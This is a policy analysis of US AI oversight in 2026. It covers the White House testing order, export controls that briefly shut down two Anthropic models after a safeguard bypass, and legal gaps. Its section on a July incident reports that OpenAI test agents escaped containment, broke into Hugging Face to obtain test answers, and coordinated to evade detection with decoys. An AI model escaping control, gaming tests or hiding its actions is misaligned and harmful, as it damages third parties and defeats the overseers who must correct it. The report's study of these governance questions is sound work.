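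In August, the White House still had no single department or official in charge of the program, which Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading together, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Lutnick shared the lead even though the order had given his department only a consulting role. His control of export licensing may explain this better than the text of the June order does. On October 5, 125 days after the order, news came that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would take over the White House's AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The intelligence director had been the proposed host of the evaluation center that Commerce fought in May.

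### The halt to CAISI's publications

On June 9, a week after the signing, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The pause was to last while agencies carried out the new order, and it came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its evaluations internally and share them with other agencies.

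The order did not require this. It classifies the new test of hacking ability but does not mention CAISI or its reports. A detailed public report on what a model can break into might help attackers choose their tools, which is a real argument for secrecy. The argument is weaker for CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which are among its best-known work. Anyone can already download the DeepSeek models it examined, and the reports warned American businesses about those models' security flaws.

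Budd (2026) made a similar point in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd praised NSA's expertise and supported its role, and also argued that CAISI's published findings help outside researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones. Budd asked the White House to keep CAISI at work alongside the other agencies and to let it publish "to the extent possible".

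The unit was still not publishing its research in early November, 152 days after the Journal's report. By then, members of Congress had spent months publicly asking for an explanation.

### Deadlines and delivery

The order was signed on June 2, so its 30-day deadlines fell on July 2 and its 60-day deadlines on August 1.

| Task | Due | Delivered | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | July 2 | Public by July 15 | 43, or 13 days late |
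| Classified test and threshold | August 1 | Apparently in place by August 3; contents secret | 62 at most |
| Voluntary framework | August 1 | Complete by August 3, according to the White House; unpublished | 62 at most |

The "coordination group" that the White House announced in mid-July is almost certainly the clearinghouse in Trump's June order. The group would let AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws and avoid duplicating each other's work. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, describes the group as fulfilling the order but does not call it a clearinghouse. The group's members and tasks match those of the clearinghouse, and no other provision of the order fits. Agencies may have begun the work before the announcement, in which case the real delay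 was shorter than 13 days. Cairncross described the group to the press, although the order had assigned the clearinghouse to Treasury.

The White House said on Monday, August 3, that the framework was complete. The August 1 deadline had fallen on a Saturday, and Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, counted it as met. But the framework may not have been entirely finished. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed it was final but gave no details. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) described the version companies were about to review as a draft. More than ten companies met ONCD on August 4, and they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, according to 高.

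Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from leaks. The test and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House has shown it only to companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House to explain how it evaluates models.

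The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and in mid-October Conner was still asking which models it covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Without a public text, it is hard to judge whether agencies met the August deadline in substance, and a developer that was not at the August meeting cannot look up whether its next model is covered or whom to ask.

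### Was the delay about roles or about policy?

The canceled signing is the clearest case of delay caused by disagreement over policy. Sacks and the others who lobbied Trump objected to government vetting, and Trump talked about the race with China. The draft had already divided the work among Treasury, NSA and CISA, and the signed order kept that division. The main change was a shorter preview period. The May 21 signing would probably have fallen through even if roles had been clear, so the 12-day delay until June 2 was almost entirely about policy, although the addition of the commerce secretary suggests that Commerce used the time to regain a little influence.

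Disagreement about who should test models accounts for at most part of the 16 days from May 5 to May 21. Commerce and ONCD were promoting rival plans, and the removal of CAISI's web page is hard to explain without that rivalry. But the White House was also undecided about vetting. A lobbyist told Politico that week that there was "no clarity" because White House factions had different views of "what should happen".

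The process took 28 days from May 5 to the signed order, which is not long for a directive that involves so many agencies. The clearinghouse had one lead agency and was apparently late, while the framework had three and was reportedly on time, so the later deadlines also don't fit the idea that more shared responsibility means more delay. Two cases prove little, though, and the clearinghouse had half as much time and depended on private companies agreeing to join. In June, when Treasury was supposed to be setting up the clearinghouse in consultation with Cairncross, he and Bessent were also quarreling over Treasury's role. That could have slowed the work, but there are no reports that it did.

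After the signing, critics continued to raise policy objections that a clearer division of labor would not have resolved. In late June, Sacks warned that restricting access to the most advanced models could undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use the voluntary scheme to extend their control over AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blamed cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and the influence of outside interests.

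The two causes are also hard to separate because choosing who would test the models was partly a policy decision. An intelligence agency would probably be more secretive and pay closer attention to foreign threats, while Commerce would probably publish more results and give more weight to the industry's interests. Officials who wanted one of these outcomes would have had good reason to fight over the assignment even if the existing mandates had been clearer.

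On this evidence, disagreement over policy caused most of the delay that can be dated. Unclear roles caused other problems. Agencies duplicated work, CAISI stopped publishing, and companies had to deal with three senior officials who disagreed about who was in charge. Testing seems to have continued throughout. NSA and CAISI were both evaluating models before the order, and CAISI was to continue doing so internally afterward.

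## What happened when AI models were restricted without a formal interagency review?

Ten days after President Trump signed the June order on AI testing, the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models so tightly that the company shut both down worldwide. Officials decided this in about 24 hours, without the review by other departments that an ordinary export license gets. The controls lasted 18 days.

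### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

Before Fable's release, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another told Politico only that officials had not objected.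 It is unclear which agency, if any, approved the release, since the June order does not require approval.

Relations between officials and Anthropic were already poor. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that about two weeks earlier, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a global telecom company without any such threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

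Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Cai and Haslett (2026) reconstructed the next day's events for Politico. In the morning Bessent met with Cairncross, Wiles and other officials. Around noon they asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to a person close to the company. Three calls followed with about half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, joined some of them. Amodei argued that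 the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and did not agree to withdraw the model. Officials had checked Amazon's findings with NSA and felt that they had "proof".

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model in any country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone.

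Treasury, Commerce, the cyber director's office and NSA all had an informal say in the decision. But Cai and Haslett name nobody from the State or Energy Departments, two of the three departments that normally review export licenses. The third is the Department of War, which includes NSA and which the licensing rules still call Defense.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and Cairncross joined them. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Meanwhile, Anthropic, Amazon and the government re-examined the evidence.

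On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The public version of Fable stayed offline until July 1, after Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

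As concessions, Anthropic trained a new filter and promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warning of serious flaws and computing power for joint research. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported. It is unclear from this statement what Anthropic had to prove, or what another developer in the same position would have to prove.

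### "Is informed" letters

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a license for exports that would not otherwise require one. These letters are private and take effect immediately. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step toward a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

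Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or several other countries. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second provision before.

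Commerce also used the first rule in a new way. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about named countries to require a license for every foreign person in the world. Commerce had also never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). And in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, is not an export. Nearly all of Fable's users used it remotely in this way. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the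 letter.

Anthropic could have applied for a license, but negotiating with Lutnick was more promising. Under the military intelligence rule, officials review applications "with a presumption of denial", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the review can take three months.

### Kessler's testimony

Kessler testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bureau's budget on July 14, two weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. The prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) dealt with enforcement, tariffs and foreign software in cars. The Anthropic letter came up during questions.

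S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler testified the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Kessler said that for such letters, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license.

The regulation on military intelligence supports Kessler's testimony, because it gives the power to BIS and does not mention other departments. The statute is harder to reconcile with that testimony. According to the text on FindLaw, it lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by letter, on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the president to identify the technologies with Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, through a process that includes a period for public comment. On a plain reading, Commerce can use a letter to control a technology sooner, but not to replace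 the process that identifies it. So unless an earlier review had already covered models like Fable, Commerce probably needed the regulation to authorize the whole order.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had raised this point in a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the statute's process, on what basis it had bypassed that process if it had not, and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

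Kessler's answers about the evidence were less clear. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, but on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, elsewhere in the department. Yet officials had told Politico that NSA checked Amazon's findings. And according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have done those tests only after the shutdown, or it may have found little wrong beforehand and failed to persuade anyone. Outsiders cannot tell which, because three days before the letter the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing.

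Under Secretary Kessler expected public standards to follow. When asked whether the administration would set industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen," according to Swift (2026) in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. He also told Representative Ami Bera that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June order.

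### The 90-day clock for ordinary licenses

An ordinary license application goes through a review with a time limit at every step. President Clinton set the limits in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's current regulation, *Part 750*, keeps them.

| Step | Calendar days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and sends it to State, Defense and Energy | 9 | 9 |
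| The three departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, whom the commerce secretary appoints, decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects can appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, decides by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| A department on the losing side can appeal | 5 | 74 |
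| The Export Administration Review Board, made up of department heads, decides by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| A department on the losing side can appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The procedure avoids most of the problems of a chain of clearances. The departments read the application at the same time, and one that misses the 30-day limit counts as having no objection. An objection sends the application up to more senior people rather than back to the start, and no department below the president has a veto. Appeals also get harder to make, because a Senate-confirmed official must sign the first and the department head must sign the second. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law behind them.

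A license applicant can also present its case in person to the Operating Committee. If BIS intends to refuse the license, it must give written notice with the legal basis and, as far as security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Anthropic, by contrast, got a letter without specific details of the security concern, and the restriction applied immediately.

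An application can take more than 90 days, because the count pauses while the applicant supplies missing information or officials check a foreign buyer, among other things, and because the president has no deadline. But an application that nobody disputes should be finished within 39 days.

The order covers license applications, not the decision to require a license, so Kessler was right that Commerce could send the letter without going through the order's steps. Those steps still give a reasonable idea of how long the government allows itself to consult several departments.

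### Was there time to wait?

If Commerce had put the proposed restriction through the same steps, starting on June 12, the departments could have taken until July 21 to agree. A dispute escalated to the highest level could have lasted until September 10. Both dates are well after the controls ended.

While departments argue over a license for a machine tool, the tool stays in the United States and the delay hurts only the exporter. But Fable was already in public use, so anyone who found the suspected flaw could have exploited it during a slow review. That is a good reason not to use the 90-day process for a model already on the market.

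The administration and Anthropic disagreed sharply about how serious the workaround was, and the urgency of the matter depends on that question. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including some from other developers, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

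Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models it compared. The government has published nothing to support the broader claim. The flaw looks minor on the public evidence, though NSA may have had better evidence that it could not share.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to cooperate. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", Cai and Haslett reported. A person close to the company replied that officials had simply set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat. Both versions may be partly true, since about five hours passed between the first request for Amodei and the letter. Officials had some reason for alarm when a company that had compared its technology to a nuclear bomb would not take a model down for repairs. But Anthropic had only an afternoon to judge a threat that it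 says nobody had described in detail.

The cyber director's office, Treasury and Commerce pressed for the shutdown, and Anthropic lists all three among the bodies it worked with in the weeks before it. Critics are therefore only partly right that one part of the government blocked what another had cleared. The offices seem to have changed their minds after Amazon's warning, which would be reasonable if the warning revealed a new kind of danger. But Anthropic had said at the release that people would probably find ways around some of the safeguards, so officials who accepted the release on those terms needed a standard for how bad a bypass had to be before they would intervene. Anthropic conceded that the industry had no such standard either, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

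The R Street Institute complained that Commerce had published no criteria and had not restricted other companies' models, although the same technique worked on them. It warned that foreign governments would now see reliance on American AI as a liability. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create that power with a transparent and fair process.

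### What a short review might have caught

An emergency review could have been much shorter than 39 days. If Commerce had given State, Defense, Energy and CAISI 48 hours to comment and counted silence as consent, the decision would have come on Sunday, June 14, two days later than it did.

Government testers could first have checked whether the danger was specific to Fable by trying the same task on other models, much as Anthropic later did. If weaker models had done equally well, restricting Fable alone would have achieved little.

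Reviewers would probably also have noticed how broad the letter was. It covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company might need to repair the flaw. American firms also lost a defensive tool because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. Lutnick corrected part of this two weeks later by exempting the staff and the trusted partners. The State Department might have raised the effect on allies. The administration had recently cleared Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations that would get Mythos, many of them overseas, and G7 leaders met in France days after the shutdown.

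A written review would also have forced officials to settle on a reason. In public they talked mostly about the flaw and Anthropic's attitude to it. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A source told Semafor that the restrictions were partly motivated by a China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). These concerns call for different remedies, since a better filter would deal with the flaw but closer checks on customers would do more about Chinese access.

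A formal interagency review might well still have ended in a restriction. NSA already wanted export controls. The Department of War, which would have had a vote, had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. But a review could have led to a narrower restriction, and Anthropic's engineers, who were in Washington by that Sunday, could have answered questions about the flaw before Lutnick signed the letter.

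## Which AI dangers fall outside existing mandates?

The Commerce Department could use export controls against Anthropic's models in June because foreigners were using them. In July the danger came from models OpenAI was testing in-house, and no agency had an equally direct way to intervene. The five Democratic senators who pressed the White House on its model evaluations in August also asked which agencies are responsible for which decisions, and which legal authorities the administration would use to restrict models. CyberScoop reported that none of the offices they wrote to commented immediately.

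Agencies can fail to deal with an AI danger for three reasons. Congress may not have given any of them the power to deal with it. An agency may have the power but too few people to use it. Or several agencies may each hold part of the power, so that none can deal with the whole danger. Only Congress can grant a missing power, while fixing a staff shortage takes money and hiring. A coordinator helps mainly when the power exists but is split.

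### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers.

At first Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had got out. The dates below come from *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and a summary of Reuters' reporting in *Reuters* (Paganini, 2026). OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters report but did not identify them.

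| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 9 | The agents start to break out of the test environment |
| July 11–13 | They attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 18–19 | OpenAI staff find evidence of the escape in their logs |
| About July 20 | The two companies first discuss the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

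The FBI and the White House science office are the only federal bodies publicly known to have heard about the break-in that month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions only "law enforcement agencies", but Reuters' sources named the FBI. The FBI therefore probably knew by July 16, three days after the attack ended and before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation.

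It is not publicly known whether the FBI opened a case, under which statute, or how quickly. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini. It is also not publicly known whether CISA, NSA or CAISI took part. In its account, OpenAI (2026) named the security firm CrowdStrike and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, as outside investigators or advisers, but no federal body. Agencies may have worked on the case privately, but none appears to have published findings.

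The most detailed outside investigation therefore depended on OpenAI's cooperation. In a September letter to the company, Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. METR could only ask for the missing logs, which the FBI could have subpoenaed.

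Members of Congress also mostly relied on requests for information. Two House members, one from each party, requested a briefing from OpenAI, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing From OpenAI*. Representative Casar called OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter insufficient because the company had not released its logs. CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry as chair of the Subcommittee on Disaster Management. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A letter alone does not compel a company to respond, but a committee can back its requests with a subpoena.

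On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, 118 days after the company's announcement. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

### Computer crime without intent

The federal law that comes closest to covering such a break-in is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The FBI can investigate an intrusion before anyone knows who is behind it, so it had the power to act on Hugging Face's report. It is less clear whom prosecutors could charge, because the Act's main hacking offenses require a person who intentionally gained access without authorization. An AI agent is not a legal person, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

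Blumenthal wrote that the break-in "could be considered a federal crime" but did not name a statute. Even proof that OpenAI's staff knew their agents might escape would probably not be enough, because the Act punishes recklessness only about the damage that follows an intentional break-in. A victim can also sue under the Act, but not for the negligent design of software. A criminal who deliberately sends an agent to break into a company is in a different position, because the criminal has the intent and the agent is just a tool.

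Federal law on reporting cyber incidents would not have filled the gap. A 2022 act requires companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but only once a final rule is in force, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule. Even with the rule in force, the duty would fall on the victim. Hugging Face might have had to report if it counted as a covered company, but OpenAI would have had to report only if it counted as a victim of its own agents. Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents involving them.

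California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that these laws arguably did not cover the July break-in. Three of the four reportable categories require actual harm, such as injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

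When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Blumenthal's letter, which drew on METR's August findings, described agents that coordinated to avoid detection and planned to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys. This account makes deception easier to show, but a lawyer could still argue that stealing test answers did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. Even a developer that has to report must provide little more than a date and a short summary.

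If an AI agent's attack caused a disaster, the Stafford Act would let the president send federal aid. The act defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An attack that shut down hospitals or payments without causing any of these would have to qualify as an "emergency", a broader category in which aid is limited to $5 million unless the president approves more. Neither declaration would let federal officials order a developer to turn off the agent.

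### Models that stay inside the company

One of the OpenAI models involved was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is built around release, so it would never have covered that model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype on its own initiative. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the framework to models that companies use internally, but developers could still decline to take part.

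The Defense Production Act comes closest to a compulsory power here. President Biden used it in 2023 to demand reporting, and it also allows the government to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. But officials must need the information to carry out the Act, which is mainly about industrial supplies for national defense, and critics of Biden's order thought that requiring safety reports stretched the Act too far. The Act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. A determined administration might try to use the allocation power on a developer's computing capacity, but that would be new. There is no express power to order a company to stop using a model.

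Emergency economic powers are a worse fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, and the transactions must involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. The president could use it much more easily against a foreign buyer of a stolen model than against an American company's prototype. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&amp;D*, allow that emergency powers may reach dangerous AI "in a true emergency". But they conclude that agencies need new legislation to require approval of models in advance, largely because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

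So no agency clearly has the power to make a developer contain a model that it uses only internally. LawAI (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute, as well as OpenAI, had disclosed serious failures to contain agents within a few weeks that summer.

### Biological weapons, published weights and stolen models

Federal law tightly restricts biological weapons but barely covers AI models that could help someone make one. It is a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending, or knowing that the student intends, a violent crime. The Health and Agriculture departments control who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. The FBI can therefore arrest a plotter, and inspectors can visit laboratories. But a developer whose model answers the plotter's questions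 will rarely have the knowledge or intent that these crimes require, and no agency has a clear power to make the developer fix the model.

CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories can test models for biological risks if the developer agrees. The June order adds little to this, because NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model depends on hacking ability. The order would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking.

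An agency would have to act on an open-weight model before its weights are published. Afterward, anyone can copy the weights and the developer loses control of them, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. The White House's voluntary testing also exempts open-weight models, and Cairncross, a top US cyber official, wants American ones adopted worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

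A law requiring approval before publication would face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing system with proper safeguards would probably survive. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Such a law would not stop foreign developers from publishing their models. Open weights also help defenders. When Anthropic's models refused much of the work of analyzing the July attack, Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

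Existing law deals best with model theft. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers stolen trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the theft benefits a foreign government, and the president can impose sanctions on foreign thieves. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. But US authorities mostly cannot arrest thieves in China, and no federal law sets a minimum standard for how developers protect their weights.

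The law's reach over distillation is less clear. In April, Kratsios told the president that foreign groups, mainly in China, were extracting American models on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Breaking into a network is a crime, but these groups can open accounts and ask a model a great many questions instead. Doing so certainly breaks the developer's terms, but since the Supreme Court narrowed the computer crime law in 2021, misusing access one is entitled to is generally not a crime under it.

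| Danger | Nearest federal power | Where it stops | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only by its developer | Defense Production Act | Gathering information and directing supplies | No agency has the power |
| Agents that break into outside systems | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Someone must have intended the break-in | Power to investigate, but none to require containment |
| Help with a biological weapon | Weapons crimes; pathogen controls | People and laboratories, not the model | Split over the weapon, missing over the model |
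| Published weights | Export controls | Information that is already public | No agency has the power |
| Theft from a developer | Economic Espionage Act; sanctions | Punishing thieves, not setting security standards | Split among several agencies |

A coordinator could probably help most with theft, because the FBI, NSA, Treasury and BIS each handle part of the response and each can contribute once it learns what the others know. Coordination could also speed up the response to an attack by AI agents or to a biological plot, but it would do little about models that stay inside a company.

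### CISA and CAISI: too few people

By June, CISA had lost a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center. The White House proposed cutting another $700 million, roughly a quarter of the agency's budget. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office in January 2025. In August 2026, Nick Andersen was still running it as acting director, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

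A senior official quoted anonymously in the Daily Herald defended the cuts as a response to excessive ambitions and mission drift, and denied that American defenses had weakened. A smaller agency could do a narrower job well, but CISA's job has grown. The June order gave it work on AI models when it was already late with the reporting rule. Staff shortages may have contributed to that delay, though companies' objections to the draft probably did too.

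The cuts may also have affected which agency got new work. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that Gold Eagle, the administration's clearinghouse for software flaws, "should fall squarely under CISA's responsibilities" and that Treasury lacked the expertise to lead it. Andersen nonetheless praised the clearinghouse. Giving the job to Treasury may have been a sensible stopgap if CISA could not take it on, but it leaves CISA, which has the closest ties to infrastructure operators, in a supporting role.

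CAISI (now CAISSI) gets $10 million a year. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary, benefits and overhead, that would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing. No official staff count seems to be public. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year and pays better than the rest of the British civil service, according to LawAI.

More staff at CISA would have made only a limited difference in July. With enough staff and access to unrestricted models, the agency might have helped Hugging Face work through more than 17,000 recorded events, though it is not known whether the company asked for help. CISA would still have had no right to OpenAI's logs.

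### The encryption disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or give the methods. The companies had told the government first. On December 2, NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). British officials, whom the United States had briefed, confirmed the discovery was valid but saw no immediate threat.

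Here the main agencies already had defined roles. A 1990 presidential directive made NSA responsible for the security of classified and military systems, and in 2022 the agency set out a timetable for replacing their older encryption. NIST writes the encryption standards for civilian agencies, and many companies follow them. In 2024 it published its first standards designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect those standards. NSA could therefore tell network operators to speed up an existing plan without anyone first having to work out who was in charge or what the replacement should be.

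It is not known when the companies approached the government, so the speed of its response cannot be measured. No law clearly required them to come forward. Their task was also easier than OpenAI's in July, because their researchers knew what the models had found and could choose when to disclose it. Even with clear roles, neither NSA nor NIST can order a private hospital or bank to replace its encryption, although Anthropic and OpenAI both moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027.

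### How much existing law already reaches

Many opponents of new government powers over AI argue that existing law covers most of the harms. Hacking, theft and biological attacks are crimes whatever tools people use, and general laws do not go out of date when a new model appears. Cairncross told a security conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials had finished it. Detailed technical rules could well go out of date that fast, but he exaggerates about regulation in general, since a simple duty to report serious incidents need not mention any particular technology.

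The states' response to the July break-in gives this argument some support. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve all its records of the intrusion. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can also demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long used these powers against companies with poor data security, so a case about poor containment of AI agents would be new but not far-fetched. Hugging Face could also sue for negligence, though its chief executive has been conciliatory.

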